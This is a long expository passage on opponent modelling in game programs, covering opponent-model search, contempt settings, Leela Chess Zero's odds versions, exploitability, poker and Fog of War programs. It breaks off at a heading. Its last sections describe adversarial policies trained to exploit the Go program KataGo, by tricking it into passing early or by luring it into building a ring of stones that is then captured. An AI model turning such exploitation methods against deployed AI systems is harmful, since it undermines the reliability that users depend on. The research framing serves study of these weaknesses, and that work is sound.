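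Reibman and Ballard reported that in particular situations their method helped at least as much as an extra ply of search. An earlier method gained much less than a ply. In 1970 James Slagle and John Dixon gave a bonus to positions with several good moves and tested this in kalah, a game in which players capture stones. The program with the bonus beat ordinary minimax by 0.21 stones on average, while searching one ply deeper gave a margin of 1.61.

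### Predicting the reply from the opponent's own evaluation

In 1993 two groups independently invented *opponent-model search*: Hiroyuki Iida and colleagues in Maastricht, and David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch in Haifa. It uses two evaluations, the program's own and the one it attributes to the opponent. At each of the opponent's turns, the program:

1. runs an ordinary minimax search with the opponent's evaluation to find the reply the opponent will choose;
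2. gives the position the score of that reply according to its own evaluation.

At its own turns, the program takes the highest of its own scores, as usual. In the example, Black chooses the first reply to A and the second reply to B. The program therefore scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.9, and plays B.

If the prediction about B is right with probability *p*, B is worth 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), which is more than 0.5 only if *p* is greater than 3/7, or about 43%. If Black would also choose the worse reply to A half the time, A is worth 0.55, and B is better only if *p* is greater than 50%.

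Opponent-model search does not make this calculation, because it treats its prediction as certain. Iida and colleagues defined two quantities to control the danger of a wrong prediction. The *possible gain* is how much the predicted result exceeds the minimax value, here 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The *risk* is how far the result falls below that value if the opponent plays the best reply instead, here 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. For the move to average more than the minimax value, the prediction must be right with a probability greater than risk / (risk + gain), which is again 3/7. One of their variants chooses the move with the highest ratio of gain to risk, and another minimizes the risk first.

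Donkers discovered another danger, which exists even when the program predicts every reply correctly. Suppose the program is wrong about B, and the second reply is really worth 0.1 to White. Black sees this and plays it, as the program predicted, but the program wrongly evaluates the reply as a blunder. Ordinary minimax is less exposed to such errors because it assumes that the opponent uses the same evaluations and would avoid the reply. Opponent-model search instead steers towards positions that the program overrates and the opponent doesn't.

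### What the tests found

In checkers, Carmel and Markovitch found a small but statistically significant improvement over ordinary search when the program knew the opponent's evaluation exactly. The improvement shrank as both sides received more computing time. Inaccurate models could make play worse.

Donkers then tested the method in three games, again giving the program its opponent's evaluation function. The worst results came from Lines of Action, a board game in which each side tries to connect all its pieces. In a 60-game match at five plies, a program with a good evaluation function beat one with a poor evaluation function 42–18 using ordinary search. The same program lost 14–46 when it used opponent-model search. Donkers attributed the loss to errors in the program's own evaluation function.

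To remove those mistakes, Donkers went back to queen against rook and gave the defender a tablebase, so that it used the opponent model only to choose among equally good defences. From the first of Browne's two starting positions, the games lasted 37.4 moves on average without the model and up to 42.2 with it. From the second, they lasted 40.3 moves on average without the model and were significantly shorter with it at seven of the eleven settings. But the two positions are mirror images after the first moves, so their difficulty can't explain why the results differ. Because the results conflict and there were only 20 games at each setting, the experiment gives little support to the method.

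The largest test used bao, an East African game that involves sowing and capturing seeds and can't end in a draw. Five programs with different evaluations played 2,000 games for each way of searching. The opponent always used an ordinary six-ply search. The totals below add up the wins of all five programs.

| How the program searched | Wins in 2,000 games |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search, 6 plies | 986 |
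| Opponent model, 6 plies | 999 |
| Opponent model used only to break ties, 6 plies | 1,074 |
| Ordinary search, 8 plies | 1,265 |
| Opponent model, 8 plies, imperfect prediction | 1,197 |
| Opponent model, 8 plies, nearly perfect prediction | 1,367 |

The program knew the opponent's evaluation, but its predictions could still be wrong because it predicted each reply with a five-ply search, while the opponent would search six plies before choosing. At eight plies, that one-ply difference was enough to make the program do worse with the model than without it. When the program predicted replies with a six-ply search instead, it won about 100 more games than ordinary search did.

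Using the model only to break ties improved the results of all five programs. This agrees with Jansen's rule that a program should always use reasonably good predictions to choose between equally good moves. At the same search depth, tie-breaking also gained much more than trusting the model completely.

### Allowing for doubt about the opponent

In Donkers's *probabilistic opponent-model search*, the program considers several types of opponent and assigns each a probability. Each type chooses its reply using its own evaluation, and the program averages over the types, weighted by their probabilities. One type always shares the program's evaluation.

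In the example, suppose Black shares White's opinion with probability 0.5 and otherwise misjudges B. B is then worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, and the program plays it. If the chance of misjudgement were 0.4, B would be worth 0.48 and the program would play A. The search now applies the 3/7 threshold itself, choosing B only when the chance of misjudgement is higher than that.

In Lines of Action, a program using the probabilistic method, with equal weight on its own evaluation and the opponent's, tied 30–30 in a match that plain opponent-model search had lost 14–46. Ordinary search still did better, winning 42–18. Against an opponent with a different evaluation, at four plies, the same program won 49–11 with the probabilistic method and 33–27 with ordinary search, but lost 28–32 with plain opponent-model search.

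In bao, Donkers tried to learn the weights from the opponent's moves. One program modelled its opponent as a mix of its own evaluation and a weaker one, though the opponent used neither. A weight of 0.63 on the program's own evaluation best fitted the opponent's choices in 100,000 positions. In games that started early enough to leave room for speculation, the program won 40.7% with that weight, 41.3% with ordinary search, and 44.6% with a weight of 0.8. The weights that best predicted the opponent were not the best ones to play with. Donkers suggests that the extra weight on the program's own evaluation probably offsets its tendency to head for positions it overrates.

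Both methods also take time, which most of these tests didn't measure because they fixed the search depth. In the queen-against-rook games, which did have a time limit, the program searched about one ply less deeply with a model than without one. The probabilistic method needs even more computation, and the extra work grows steeply with depth. An extra ply helps a modern engine less than it helped Belle, but a model still has to improve play by more than the lost depth would have. Donkers concluded that opponent models improve play only in very favourable circumstances.

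### Contempt

Tournament programs have long used a much simpler opponent model, a single number called *contempt*. An engine with positive contempt scores a draw as worse than equality. For example, an engine may have to choose between repeating moves for a draw and continuing in a position that it scores at −0.10 pawns. Without contempt, it scores the draw at 0 and takes it. With a contempt of 0.20 pawns, it scores the draw at −0.20 and plays on. Against a stronger opponent, negative contempt makes the engine accept a draw even when its position is slightly better.

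This changes nothing unless the search reaches a draw. Stockfish's developers therefore designed their version to also keep the engine from simplifying too early when it was slightly worse. According to their notes in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326* (2018), a contempt of 0.40 pawns added 30 Elo points against an old version about 130 points weaker. By the Elo formula, that raises the expected score from 0.68 to about 0.72.

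The setting that worked best against a weaker opponent was too risky against an equal one. In games against the current version, settings up to 0.20 passed the developers' test for lost strength, and 0.25 failed. The developers made 0.20 the default as a compromise between risk and safety. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180209-1807* (2018) records that a few weeks later they made the setting vary with the engine's evaluation of the position.

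Contempt stopped working when Stockfish replaced its handwritten evaluation with a neural network. The developers removed the option in June 2021, writing that they had "tried quite hard" but that "nothing really worked" (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058* (2021)). They advised anyone who still wanted it to use a version from July 2020. Stockfish 16.1 removed the handwritten evaluation.

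Leela Chess Zero's network already predicted wins, draws and losses separately, and in 2020 its developers let users change the value of a draw. This had little effect on the openings the engine chose. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes a feature that adjusts the predictions themselves. The user enters the players' ratings, and the engine recalculates the chances of each result for players with that accuracy and difference in strength.

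Modelling the opponent can change which move the engine chooses, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that between equal players a quiet position produces 1% wins, 98% draws and 1% losses, and a sharp one produces 30%, 40% and 30%. Both have an expected score of 0.5. Against a weaker opponent, the quiet position might produce 3%, 97% and 0%, and the sharp one 45%, 37% and 18%. The expected scores are then 0.515 and 0.635, so the engine chooses the sharp position.

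In *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, Sadler describes using the feature to find openings for White against an opponent rated 400 points lower. The developers offer a setting halfway between objective and practical evaluation, and warn that higher values gradually lead to overplaying. But the adjustment doesn't weaken the search, which still finds combinations that the opponent would miss. In the small tree, the adjustment would help Leela choose Press over Trade, though it wouldn't make Leela play Gamble if the search had found the refutation.

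### Keeping the opponent fallible in a deep search

Leela's search also contains an accidental opponent model. It explores one line after another, returns more often to moves that have done well, and scores a position by the average over all its visits rather than by taking maxima and minima. Early on, the visits include many of the opponent's weaker replies. As the search continues, the visits concentrate on the best reply, and the average approaches the minimax score.

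In the example, suppose 70% of the early visits after B go to Black's second reply. B then scores 0.69, well above A. If the share falls to 5% as the search continues, B scores 0.235 and the engine switches to A, because the calculation no longer accounts for the opponent's fallibility.

This is a handicap for versions of Leela that start without a queen or another piece and need their opponents to make mistakes. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that longer searches improved their play only up to a point, after which it began to resemble that of engines that are stronger in normal chess but weaker at odds. It proposes freezing the shares of visits to the opponent's replies after a set number of visits, so that the engine can search its own moves more deeply without making the simulated opponent stronger. Playing without its queen and searching 800 positions per move, the engine won 57.81%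 of games with this change and 35.25% without it. Leela's odds-playing programs gained 150 rating points against people online.

The frozen shares describe an early stage of Leela's calculation, which may not match how people go wrong. A network trained on human games, such as Maia-3, could supply the probabilities instead. But Maia-3 predicts only about 57% of moves correctly, and blunders are harder to predict than other moves. A 57% chance of one predicted reply is enough to justify B. If B worked only after two such replies in a row, the chance would fall to about 33%, below the 3/7 that White needs.

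## How much can a program win from a theoretically lost position?

In an odds game, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Nobody has solved these starting positions, but a side that begins down a knight or more almost certainly loses against perfect play. Minimax therefore rates all of that side's moves equally, as losses, and any points the side scores come from the opponent's mistakes.

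The best-known programs for such games are versions of Leela Chess Zero that anyone can play on Lichess. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) announced the first, which starts without a knight. Others start without a rook, a queen or several pieces. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), these programs had played over a million games by 6 December 2025, about 70% of them at queen odds.

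### How the odds versions work

The first versions of Leela for piece-odds games combined an ordinary Leela network with contempt, a setting that adjusts the predicted results for a difference in strength. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the quality of play fell quickly as the handicap grew. A missing bishop caused particular trouble because the network played as if it were still there. Each bishop moves on squares of only one colour, so losing one weakens the pawn structure on that colour. The version for mixed handicaps therefore starts with both bishops or neither.

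The developers then trained networks specifically for odds games. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and the developer Kolby McGowan, in the same TalkChess thread, describe the main steps:

1. Start from a strong Leela network. Training from nothing would take millions of games.
2. Have a version of Leela play 100,000 to 500,000 games without the piece, against a network that imitates human play.
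3. Train the strong network further on those games.
4. Test the result against other human-like networks.

For the queen-odds version, notune, in *LeelaQueenOdds*, used the Maia network for players rated 1900 as the training opponent.

The two sides never swap colours in the training games, so the network learns to predict strong moves for White and human moves for Black. The search can then look for positions where the human move is likely to be a mistake. To play Black, the program has to swap the colours before it passes the position to the network.

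The network also learns what results to expect against such an opponent. notune warns that the queen-odds network rates its own starting position as completely equal. This makes the network useless for analysing normal games but helps it in odds games. An ordinary engine that is a queen down scores almost every line as hopeless, so its scores are little help in finding lines that are hard for a human. The odds network can rate some of those positions well above others.

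The search must also treat the opponent as fallible, which the search-contempt method described in the previous section does. In notune's published settings for White, the search fixes each opponent reply's share of visits after 40 visits to a position, while the whole search may cover 15,000 positions. Such a low limit can make Leela overlook a strong reply and blunder. McGowan says that newer versions allocate some of the later visits by the fixed shares and the rest by ordinary search, which prevents most of these blunders. They also search more positions once the game is no longer objectively lost, when a blunder could throw away a draw or a win.

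All the odds versions avoid even exchanges. By the traditional count (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), a player with all the pieces has 39 points and a player without the queen has 30, a ratio of 1.3. If they exchange all the rooks, bishops and knights, they have 17 and 8 points left, a ratio of more than two. Kaufman (2025) argues in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that the side behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, human or not.

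Avoiding exchanges also makes games longer. Suppose a human with a winning position has a 1% chance of throwing the win away on each move. They would still have the win after 35 moves 70% of the time, but after 70 moves only 49% of the time. In one series of games, Leela started without its queen but with a knight's worth of compensation, and the people who beat it needed more than 70 moves on average.

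### Results against strong players

The table gives Leela's results in several matches and groups of games. A time control of 3+2 means three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move.

| Opponent | Leela starts without | Time control | Leela's result | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | knight | 15+10 | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses | 83% |
| Awonder Liang, 2024 | knight | 3+2 | 6 wins, 4 draws | 80% |
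| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | knight | blitz | 14–2 | 88% |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | rook | 3+2 | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses | 68% |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | rook | mostly 3+2 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | 75% |
| Club event in Jerusalem, 2025 | rook | 90+30 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | 71% |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | queen (Xiong without a knight) | 3+1 | 14–20 | 41% |

Most of these figures come from people involved in the project. Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) reported the unofficial match with Lenderman, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reported the games with Liang. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) independently reported the 14–2 result against Nakamura, then ranked second in the world. Nakamura also drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, which is faster than blitz.

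The missing rook made less difference than Nakamura expected. By the Elo formula, the two results put Leela about 210 points lower at rook odds than at knight odds. That is close to the 200-point gap in the project's estimates for slow games, which put a fair opponent at 2400 for rook odds and 2600 for knight odds. But the estimates rest on little data. The Jerusalem event had only two games at knight odds, and Leela won both.

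The Xiong match was part of a public challenge. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played at 3+0 and similar speeds, so the organizers allowed 3+1. Three grandmasters and nine international masters tried at that speed, and only Xiong, rated over 2700 in blitz, won. The runner-up, international master Felix Xie, lost 25–32. In March 2026 the project opened a second challenge, in which Leela starts without either knight.

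### How much does extra time help the human?

Leela took only one or two seconds a move in the queen-for-knight games and also played at blitz speed in Jerusalem, so a slower time control mainly helps the human. Liang won none of the ten games at 3+2, but won one and drew three of four slower games.

The project compared the two large groups of rook-odds games in the table. In blitz, Leela performed at 2909 against opponents with an average rating of 2714. In Jerusalem, it performed at 2321 against opponents averaging 2166. The project concludes that the slower time control in Jerusalem helps the human by about 600 rating points, slightly more than the usual estimate of 500 for normal chess.

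But the two groups differ in more than their time controls. Most of the Jerusalem players were aged between 12 and 23, and players that young are often stronger than their ratings. Leela also performed better against the stronger players there, at 2417 against those with titles. Using that figure reduces the gap with the blitz result to about 490 points.

In the TalkChess thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (Kaufman, 2026), the chess programmer Chris Whittington objects that blitz results prove nothing because people make too many simple errors at that speed. Kaufman replies that a strong grandmaster playing at 3+1 isn't very different from a player rated 2200 with 30 minutes, and that cheating is harder to detect in slow games for prizes. Whittington's objection is a good reason not to treat a blitz win over a grandmaster as a win over the grandmaster's best chess, but the games are still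 informative because a shorter time control is another way of making the opponent more fallible.

The Jerusalem games also show that Leela's wins don't depend entirely on blitz blunders. Its 18 wins at rook odds came from complicated tactics, and few of the human errors were obvious, according to the project. Typically, Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until its opponent made a serious error that made the game close, and then won through the opponent's further small errors. The five people who won did so by simplifying into winning endings.

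Every winner had a Lichess accuracy score of at least 97%, and some losers scored as high as 92%. The project concludes that winning with an extra rook requires near-perfect play. That may be an overstatement, because Lichess bases accuracy on its winning-chances curve, so a player who is far ahead can make some inaccurate moves and keep a high score.

### What do the online games add?

Matches with masters cover only a few handicaps. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (Gillen, 2025) plots the results of Lichess games by the human's rating and time control, at handicaps ranging from two knights to a queen and both rooks. Gillen estimated Leela's rating at each handicap by fitting a curve to the results and finding the human rating that would score 50%. At the smallest handicaps, too few people were strong enough to reach 50%, so those estimates are extrapolated.

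Gillen suspects these estimates are a couple of hundred points too high. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller advantage, while those who lose keep trying. Many also copy Leela's fast play and don't use all their time. Another participant in the discussion added that people may resign early because the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch. A few enthusiasts can also distort the results. One person played more than a thousand games, which produced a visible spike in one of the graphs.

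Practice against the program probably matters too. A player with a blitz rating of about 2470 reported needing roughly 70 games at 5+3 to score above 50% at queen odds. Xiong had a losing record on the first day he tried the challenge, and said that playing many one-minute games against the queen-odds version helped him win. A rating from normal chess therefore can't fully predict how someone will do against Leela.

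### Would an ordinary engine do as well?

People often say online that strong players who easily beat Stockfish at queen odds lose to Leela at the same odds. In the TalkChess thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a participant calls Leela's odds versions "vastly superior" to Stockfish at this task. A proper test would have the same people play both programs at the same time control. The claim is hard to judge from anecdotes because the performance of Leela's queen-odds version ranged from 2000 to 2700 in 2024, depending on the time control. Someone who beats Stockfish in a 15-minute game and loses to Leela in a three-minute game may have lost only because they had less time.

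The closest comparison between results against humans is at knight odds. The grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 in 2020, according to the title of a report by Doggers listed in the *'AI chess' directory* on gwern.net. Marcogio9 reports that a later version, Komodo Dragon, won three games, drew eight and lost ten across three matches against grandmasters, and calls this the best earlier result at 15+10. That is a score of 33%, compared with Leela's 83% against Lenderman at the same time control. If the grandmasters were equally strong, the difference would be 400 rating points.

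They may not have been, and the Lenderman match was informal. In a later count with more games, Leela had 19 wins, 3 draws and 2 losses, though Lenderman had reportedly started playing too fast after ten games. Still, a 50-point difference in percentage score is too large to confidently attribute to one tired or careless opponent. It also fits Kaufman's recollection that around 2015 Komodo was roughly even with typical grandmasters at knight odds in 3+2 games. Leela now beats much stronger grandmasters at that speed. Part of that progress must come from better networks and hardware rather than from modelling the opponent.

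An experiment in *Search-contempt* separates the two causes better because it changes the search while keeping the opponent fixed. At queen odds, Leela's ordinary search won 35% of games with 800 positions per move, its best result, and 25% with 20,000. The search that keeps treating the opponent as fallible won 82% with 20,000 positions.

If those percentages are expected scores, the best new result is about 365 rating points above the best ordinary one, far more than the 150 points gained against people online. The experiment used a single opponent, whose mistakes may have suited the new search unusually well.

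Kaufman also reports that Leela's odds versions do far better than any normal engine against programs trained on human games, but he expects a smaller advantage against traditional engines. That would make sense if the advantage comes partly from avoiding exchanges, which helps against any opponent, and partly from expecting mistakes in places where humans make them and traditional engines don't.

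### The LessWrong experiment

A 2023 experiment on the discussion site LessWrong used ordinary engines to study how much extra material can make up for a difference in skill. Its author played Stockfish with various handicaps and concluded that it could not reliably win without its queen, even against an amateur. When the queen-odds version of Leela appeared, critics replied that the experiment had tested the wrong program. Participants estimated the author's rating at 1600 or lower. If the Elo formula works for odds games, Leela would have an expected score of about 0.91 against a player rated 1600, even at the bottom of the 2000–2700 range.

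The result for Stockfish is still valid. The mistake was to treat an engine that is superhuman in normal chess as a good estimate of the best possible play at queen odds. One critic voted against including the post in the site's annual review for this reason. Another liked the post more because a commenter had suggested using online games to build a Stockfish that could trick players of a given strength, and Leela's developers later did something very similar.

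That second critic recalled that the original discussion had offered two explanations for Stockfish's poor results: Stockfish had not trained on positions where it was a queen down, and it didn't try to exploit weak play. The critic had expected the second to matter more, but found the evidence unclear. Contempt addressed the second problem and led to reasonable openings, but Leela began beating grandmasters only with the specially trained networks, which address both.

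Ordinary Leela coped better without a rook and a knight than without a single bishop, although the bishop is worth much less. This supports the first explanation, since it suggests that an engine can play badly just because a position is unfamiliar. The search-contempt experiment supports the second, since changing only the search more than doubled the win rate. Both problems evidently hold ordinary engines back, but nobody has measured how much each contributes at queen odds.

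### How close are these programs to the best response?

The odds versions are specialized for odds games. Stockfish would beat the queen-odds version in a normal game. One participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that the knight-odds version was tactically weaker than normal Leela and could fail to convert winning endgames, though people rarely took advantage.

Programs also lose when the handicap is large enough. One person who had played only about 15 normal games of chess beat Leela after several attempts when it started without its knights and bishops. Leela had only a queen and two rooks besides its king and pawns, and once it had exchanged one of those three pieces and given up more material, the human could examine every possible threat. Gillen agreed that the human is usually winning once Leela is down to a couple of pieces, unless they stalemate it by accident.

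A best response would presumably score more than Leela does, because Leela misses some fairly simple chances. Its training leads it to estimate its expected score from the starting position at about half a point, so if the opening goes well for the human, it often accepts a draw by repetition. This is sensible against a player who would score 50% at those odds, but against a weaker player Leela could score more on average by playing on. In Jerusalem, weaker players took these early draws while stronger ones declined them, which helps explain why Leela performed better against stronger opposition.

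Blocked positions cause a similar problem. In July 2025, a TalkChess member with a Lichess rating of 2082 drew three 3+2 games against the rook-odds version by locking the pawns together and moving back and forth. One game lasted 125 moves. The method gives up the winning chances of an extra rook but leaves Leela few chances to provoke an error.

Gillen thinks moderate improvement is still possible, mainly from longer searches and from adapting to individual opponents. The networks learned from imitations of thousands of players combined, but a program could search one person's past games for recurring mistakes. It would need to keep its model of that person up to date, since people like Xiong learn from playing it.

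## What does a player risk by exploiting an opponent?

As in Matching Pennies, a player who exploits an opponent's habit can be exploited in turn. This risk is easy to measure in rock-paper-scissors, where a win can be scored as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. An opponent can beat any fixed choice every time, so the minimax-optimal strategy is *mixed*, meaning it chooses at random with set probabilities. It plays each option with probability 1/3 and scores 0 on average against any opponent.

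Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The random player still averages 0. A player who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, for an average of 0.25. But if the opponent switches to always playing scissors, that player loses every round, for an average of -1.

The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much it loses, relative to the game's value, against the opponent best suited to beat it. It is 0 for choosing at random and 1 for always playing paper. A player who plays paper with probability *w* and otherwise chooses at random gains 0.25*w* from this opponent and has an exploitability of *w*.

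### Limiting the risk in advance

A better compromise is to play rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds of the time. This gains 0.17 with an exploitability of 0.33, while the simple mixture gains only 0.08 at the same exploitability. The improvement comes from dropping scissors, which does worst against this opponent, and keeping rock in case the opponent switches to scissors.

*Restricted Nash response*, which Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling introduced in 2007, finds such compromises. As in the earlier tic-tac-toe example, the player assumes that the opponent follows the model with some probability, and otherwise plays the best reply to the player's strategy. The player then chooses the strategy with the highest average score. In rock-paper-scissors, the results are:

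| Chance that the model is right | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain if it is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

A player choosing only between the random strategy and always playing paper would need to be 80% sure the model was right before switching to paper. According to Milec and colleagues, Johanson's group showed that varying the probability gives all the best trade-offs, so no other strategy gains more at the same exploitability.

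The calculation requires solving the whole game, which is impossible in large games. Earlier programs for such games searched a few moves ahead and assumed perfect play after that, so they missed any mistakes the opponent would make later. Milec and colleagues keep using the opponent model beyond the search depth. They tested this in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Against three of four opponents with crude habits, the new method raised winnings from 1 to 2.3, 1 to 4.2 and 3 to 5 chips a hand. Against the other, both methods won 5. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, the average rose only from 2.48 to 2.54, so the benefit depends heavily on when the opponent makes mistakes.

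### Gambling with the opponent's gifts

A player using restricted Nash response can still lose if their model of the opponent is wrong. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm's *safe exploitation* removes this risk on average in games that the same players repeat many times. The player keeps track of how much the opponent has given away through mistakes and never risks more than that.

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors offers no such gifts, because the random strategy scores 0 on average against every choice. Suppose the opponent has a fourth option, Blank, which loses to everything. If the opponent plays Blank, the random player gains 1 and can play paper in the next round without risking a total below 0. If the opponent then plays scissors, the player's total falls back to 0 and the player returns to choosing at random. If the opponent plays rock instead, the total rises to 2, which the player can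 risk in later rounds.

Lucky wins don't count as gifts. Suppose a player in a two-round game of rock-paper-scissors chooses at random in the first round, then plays paper in the second if they won the first and chooses at random otherwise. An opponent who expects this will play scissors after losing the first round. The player averages 0 in the first round, but a third of the time they win it and then lose 1 point in the second, so they lose a third of a point on average over the two rounds.

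The method guarantees at least the game's value on average, but a particular gamble may still be unwise. Points already won are worth as much as any others, so a player who only wants the highest expected score has no reason to gamble more freely just because they have received a gift. However, what the gift reveals about the opponent can be a good reason to change strategy.

### Learning during the match

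*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider et al., 2025) examines whether a player who starts without a model of the opponent can learn to exploit them while risking only a fixed amount. Its results are for symmetric zero-sum games, where a minimax-optimal player never loses on average but may also win nothing. Standard learning algorithms try to do nearly as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Their shortfall, called *regret*, grows roughly with √*T* over *T* rounds. Such an algorithm may therefore lose an amount on the order of √*T* to a strong opponent, but its winnings from an exploitable one can grow in proportion to *T*.

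Müller and colleagues combine the two approaches:

1. Play almost entirely by the minimax-optimal strategy, with a small weight on what the learning algorithm suggests.
2. After each round, estimate how much better the best fixed strategy would have done.
3. When that lead passes a threshold, double the weight on learning and restart the learning algorithm.

The gains from the completed phases cover all but one point of the possible loss in the next. By the algorithm's own estimates, the first three phases gain at least 1, 2 and 4 points compared with minimax-optimal play, and the fourth can lose at most 8, so the total loss is at most 1. Like safe exploitation, the algorithm takes larger risks only after it has gained from the opponent's mistakes.

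This protection makes learning slow. For a match of 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the settings in the proof give learning an initial weight of less than 1%. Against the opponent who plays rock half the time, that weight would take about 2,250 rounds on average to double for the first time, which is longer than the match. The algorithm can also only make choices that the minimax-optimal strategy sometimes makes. A player who sees only the results of its own choices can't try other choices often enough to learn from them without risking more than a fixed amount.

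In tests on Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king, the new algorithm began exploiting some opponents within 1,000 rounds. Against one who always bet with a jack, the minimax-optimal strategy gained nothing extra. The new algorithm played cautiously at first, then won at close to the best possible rate. A standard learning algorithm reached the same rate but lost money first. Against an opponent who played at random a fifth of the time and perfectly otherwise, the new algorithm did only slightly better than minimax-optimal play. Each test had just five repetitions.

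### How much does an equilibrium player give up in poker?

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker program that reads the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. During training, it played against earlier versions of itself and a set of opponents with typical human faults, such as folding too often or betting with everything. The researchers then tested it against those opponents and some new ones. They also tested it with the record hidden to measure the record's value.

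The table gives average winnings per hand in big blinds, the standard unit of betting. The last column averages what a best response would win from each opponent.

| Game and opponents | Equilibrium | Program without the record | Program with the record | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, seen in training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, seen in training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
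| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

Against a Kuhn poker player who always folds, the equilibrium strategy gives up most of the possible winnings, earning 0.14 a hand when betting every time would earn 1. But it still profits on average, unlike equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors, because many poker mistakes lose money even to an opponent who isn't trying to exploit them.

Murgoci and colleagues also played their program against an equilibrium strategy in Leduc, and it nearly broke even. This is a weak test of safety, because an equilibrium player doesn't try to exploit anyone. Always playing paper would also break even against the random player in rock-paper-scissors, even though no strategy is more exploitable. The test opponents didn't learn either, although one switched between two styles every 50 hands.

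Leading programs for full-scale poker, including DeepStack, Libratus and AlphaHoldem, have mostly approximated an equilibrium. In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least breaking even on average when the players take turns in each position, and it needs no information about the opponent. This suits matches against professionals, who make fewer large mistakes and would notice if a program became predictable. An approximation can come very close to this guarantee. Cepheus, a program for two-player limit Texas hold'em presented by University of Alberta researchers in 2015, would lose less than one big blind per 1,000 hands even to a best response.

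### Chess with hidden pieces

Players face the same choice in Fog of War chess, where they see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) introduced Obscuro, which beat the game's top-ranked player 16–4.

Obscuro has to vary its moves, since an opponent who could predict them would effectively be playing ordinary chess while Obscuro still couldn't see the whole board. For example, White can threaten Black's king with the queen on the second move, and Black may not know the queen is there. Blocking the queen's path every time would leave Black worse off elsewhere, so Black sometimes leaves the king exposed. In 10,000 games Obscuro played against itself, ten ended within six moves a side, all because one side failed to guard against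 such an attack. Zhang and Sandholm think most or all of these games are consistent with perfect play. If so, even a perfect player would occasionally lose to a beginner within a few moves, which can't happen in ordinary chess if the starting position is a draw.

They also describe an endgame in which Obscuro, slightly behind, gave up material to attack the opposing king. By then choosing at random between two bishop moves, it had a 50% chance of capturing the king, whatever the opponent did. They think the attack was probably the best choice against a perfect opponent. Against a weak one, continuing the endgame patiently would probably win more often, because a failed attack leaves Obscuro far behind.

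Zhang and Sandholm chose not to have Obscuro model its opponents, and they accept that a program designed to exploit weak players might do better against them. The loss appears to be small. Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against people rated 1450 to 2006, so even a perfect opponent model could have added at most three wins.

Obscuro only approximates an equilibrium, and its method doesn't guarantee low exploitability. It has beaten strong players, but an opponent who prepared specifically for it might still beat it.

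### Strong Go programs that are easy to exploit

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, shows how large that difference can be. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat it. These adversaries played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. When searching, they used KataGo's network to predict its replies, much as opponent-model search uses an evaluation function.

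The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, that adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

They then trained a second adversary, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It encourages KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and often that prediction changes only one move before the capture. The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

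Any opponent's results against a player set a lower limit on that player's exploitability, because the most effective opponent against that player must do at least as well. When both sides play each colour equally often, perfect play scores 0.5 on average against perfect play. If the colours were split equally in those 1,000 games, KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

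The adversary beats KataGo but plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. Since KataGo beats amateurs, the three form a cycle that no set of ratings can describe. The adversary is a real counterpart of Tuned, the invented player from the discussion of ratings.

People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The researcher even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

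### Attempts to repair the weakness

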